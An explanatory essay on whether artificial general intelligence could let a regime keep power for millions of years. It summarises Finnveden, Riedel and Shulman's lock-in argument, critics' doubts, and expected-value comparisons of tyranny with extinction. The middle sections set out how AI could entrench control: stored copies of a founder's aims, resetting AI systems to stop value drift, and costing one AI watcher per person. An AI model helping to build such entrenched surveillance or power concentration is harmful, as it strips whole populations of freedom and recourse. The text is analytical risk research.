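Taking power in a coup doesn't guarantee keeping it, but in *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to keep someone in power for a million years. They define AGI as AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, so superintelligence wouldn't be required. They don't claim that anyone is likely to do this.

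A regime would need a record of its aims that could settle questions its founder never considered. Written rules do this poorly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of genetic engineering. The founder could instead spend years explaining his views to an AI system and then store a copy of it, or store a copy of his own brain if technology allowed. Later AI systems could then consult the stored copy.

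The record would also have to survive copying. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong before the next check. If the system keeps three copies and goes with the majority, it makes a mistake only when at least two are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

With five copies, the chance falls to about 0.001%. More copies can make it as small as anyone likes, provided the errors are independent. A meteorite could destroy every copy in one building, so the regime would keep copies all over the world.

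A perfectly copied AI could still change its aims as it learns, because its values might be mixed up with everything else it knows, as human values seem to be. To prevent this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could regularly restore its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently and see whether they agreed. If some argument kept changing their minds, the regime could ban it. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology so that few new questions came up.

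Finally, the regime would have to stop people from overthrowing it. The most thorough method would be to have one AI system watch each person at all times. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. For 8.2 billion people, that is:

8.2 billion × $10 × 8,760 hours ≈ $720 trillion a year

This cost is about seven times what the world economy produced in 2022. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At the slowest rate, the cost would fall to about $20 trillion after 20 years, and at the fastest, to $2.4 trillion after ten. A regime could probably manage with much less, because it would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for other planets.

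Finnveden and colleagues are confident that a regime could store its aims and defend itself, but less sure that it could align its AI systems and prevent their aims from drifting. Alignment would be easier for the regime than it is for AI companies today, because the regime could use systems no smarter than people, test them as slowly as it liked and forbid everyone else from building better ones. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it meets aliens. They are most confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, because it could survive there even if it stagnated.

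### What could still bring it down

Others are more doubtful. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and social change. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument about AI, and his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

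A ruler who lived for thousands of years would have many opportunities for a change of heart, and the obedient AI systems that had carried out his arrests would also carry out his reforms. He could prevent this by ordering the systems to ignore any later change of mind, but Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would want to bind themselves like that. A change of heart may be the best hope under a single immortal ruler, but he could also become crueller, and his subjects would have no influence over which happened.

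A ruling group could split, as Stalin's heirs did. If each member had loyal AI systems, a quarrel could become a civil war. The members could avoid this by agreeing on a compromise and building AI systems to enforce it on all of them, an option earlier ruling groups didn't have. A regime is probably most fragile before it reaches such an agreement. But it could first become stable enough to last a few decades, then use that time to plan how to last for centuries.

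New technology has often upset the existing order, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. A dominant regime could suppress inventions that threatened it, but it might not recognise all of them in time. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about hacking, because a single flaw could affect the whole world if one system controlled everything.

Totalitarian governments are also bad at noticing danger. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, partly because his officials were afraid to bring him bad news. AI advisers would not have this fear, but a ruler who retrained every adviser that displeased him would end up just as badly informed.

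Even a very small yearly chance of collapse would eventually end a regime if it stayed constant, but it might fall as the regime learned from its mistakes. The end of one tyranny also wouldn't guarantee lasting freedom, because another could follow. If a free world had a 0.1% chance each year of falling under a regime that nobody could remove, the chance of this happening within 1,000 years would be about 63%.

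Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never falls, and rises to 25% if that number falls to one. He calls these figures guesswork, and he made them long before anyone had built AI systems like today's. But the difference between 0.1% and 25% shows how much his estimate depends on whether somewhere remains outside the regime's control.

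It also leads him to warn that fear of other disasters could persuade countries to form a world government, which might then become totalitarian. The same concern applies to a single international project to build superintelligence, which some people favour because it would end the race between companies. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising AI development unless necessary to reduce other risks. Someone who expects competing companies to cause human extinction could accept that advice and still support a single project.

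### Bad futures without a tyrant

A dystopia could become permanent without a dictator. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Dystopia*, Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias into three kinds by how many of the people living in them want them. An enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants, and the book-summary company Shortform gives the example of an economic race that leaves most people with extremely low wages. A desired dystopia is one that most people want, such as a world that willingly gives up all further progress.

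Permanent totalitarian control is an enforced dystopia, so the regime has to keep defeating its opponents forever. Nobody enforces an undesired dystopia, but people can escape it only if they cooperate. A desired dystopia may be the most stable, because hardly anyone is trying to escape it.

A regime could also make people want the dystopia it had forced on them. Caplan suggests that drugs or genetic engineering might make people so docile that rulers no longer needed much violence, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The subjects might be fairly happy. This would be a great improvement if we judge a future by how much people suffer, but it might be almost none if we care about everything humanity could have achieved.

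### How bad it would be

If a world dictatorship has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it will last 1/0.01 = 100 years on average. It has a 37% chance of surviving its first century, but only about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. At 100 million births a year, about ten billion people would be born under it over 100 years. That would be an appalling amount of oppression, but it would be a lesser catastrophe than a permanent dictatorship if humanity then recovered and lived freely for the rest of a million years.

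To compare it with extinction, let a year of free civilisation be worth 1, a year after extinction 0 and a year under the regime *q*. If the population stays constant, the loss from the dictatorship as a share of the loss from immediate extinction is:

(share of the future spent under the regime) × (1 − *q*)

The table gives the result for a future of one million years. The last three columns show the loss when life under the regime is half as good as free life, worth nothing overall, or as bad as free life is good.

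| Yearly chance of collapse | Expected years of tyranny | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0 | *q* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| One in a million | 632,000 | 32% | 63% | 126% |
| None | 1,000,000 | 50% | 100% | 200% |

A regime that never falls is as bad as extinction if its subjects' lives have no value overall, and worse if their lives are worse than not living. If their lives are worth a fifth as much as free ones, the loss is 80% as large as from extinction. Under Greaves's test, the takeover would then be an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 90%.

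Nobody living under the regime would know which row described it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the regime has a 1% yearly risk of collapse and a 10% chance that it can't fall at all. With *q* at 0, the expected loss is about 10% of the loss from extinction, nearly all of it from the chance that the regime is permanent. Each year the regime survives is evidence that it can't fall. If it survived 200 years, the chance that it is permanent would rise from 10% to about 45%, and if it survived 500 years, to about 94%.

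The difference between a long tyranny and an endless one matters much less to people already alive. Someone with 40 years left would spend an average of about 33 of them under a regime with a 1% yearly chance of collapse, and all 40 under a permanent one. On a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive, the two regimes are almost equally bad.

A temporary tyranny also takes up a larger share of the future if the future is short. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to last 1,000 years and to spend roughly 91 of them under the regime in the example. With *q* at 0, the loss would then be about 9% of the loss from extinction, instead of 0.01%. This assumes the regime doesn't change the risk of extinction. It might lower the risk by preventing wars, or raise it by ignoring warnings, as Stalin did.

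Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism could be worse than extinction. That depends on whether *q* would be below 0. Most people who lived under Stalin or Mao wanted to go on living, which is some evidence that life under a brutal regime can be worth living. But this evidence may not apply to a ruler with loyal AI systems, who would not need human workers and soldiers as Stalin and Mao did.

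Even then, a small chance of escape could make survival better than extinction. If a year under the regime is as bad as a free year is good, extinction is better only if the regime's chance of collapsing each year is below about 1.6 in a million. Someone who gives much more weight to suffering would need a higher chance of escape to prefer survival.

A small possibility of change is therefore worth a great deal. If life under a permanent regime were worth nothing overall, the loss would be as great as the loss from extinction. Giving people a one in 10,000 chance each year of ending the regime would reduce that loss to 1%. Finnveden and colleagues suggest it might be good to build institutions that resist all change except through a few processes people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. AI systems that kept elections honest for a million years would use much the same technology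 as a permanent dictatorship, but people could still vote to change the rules.
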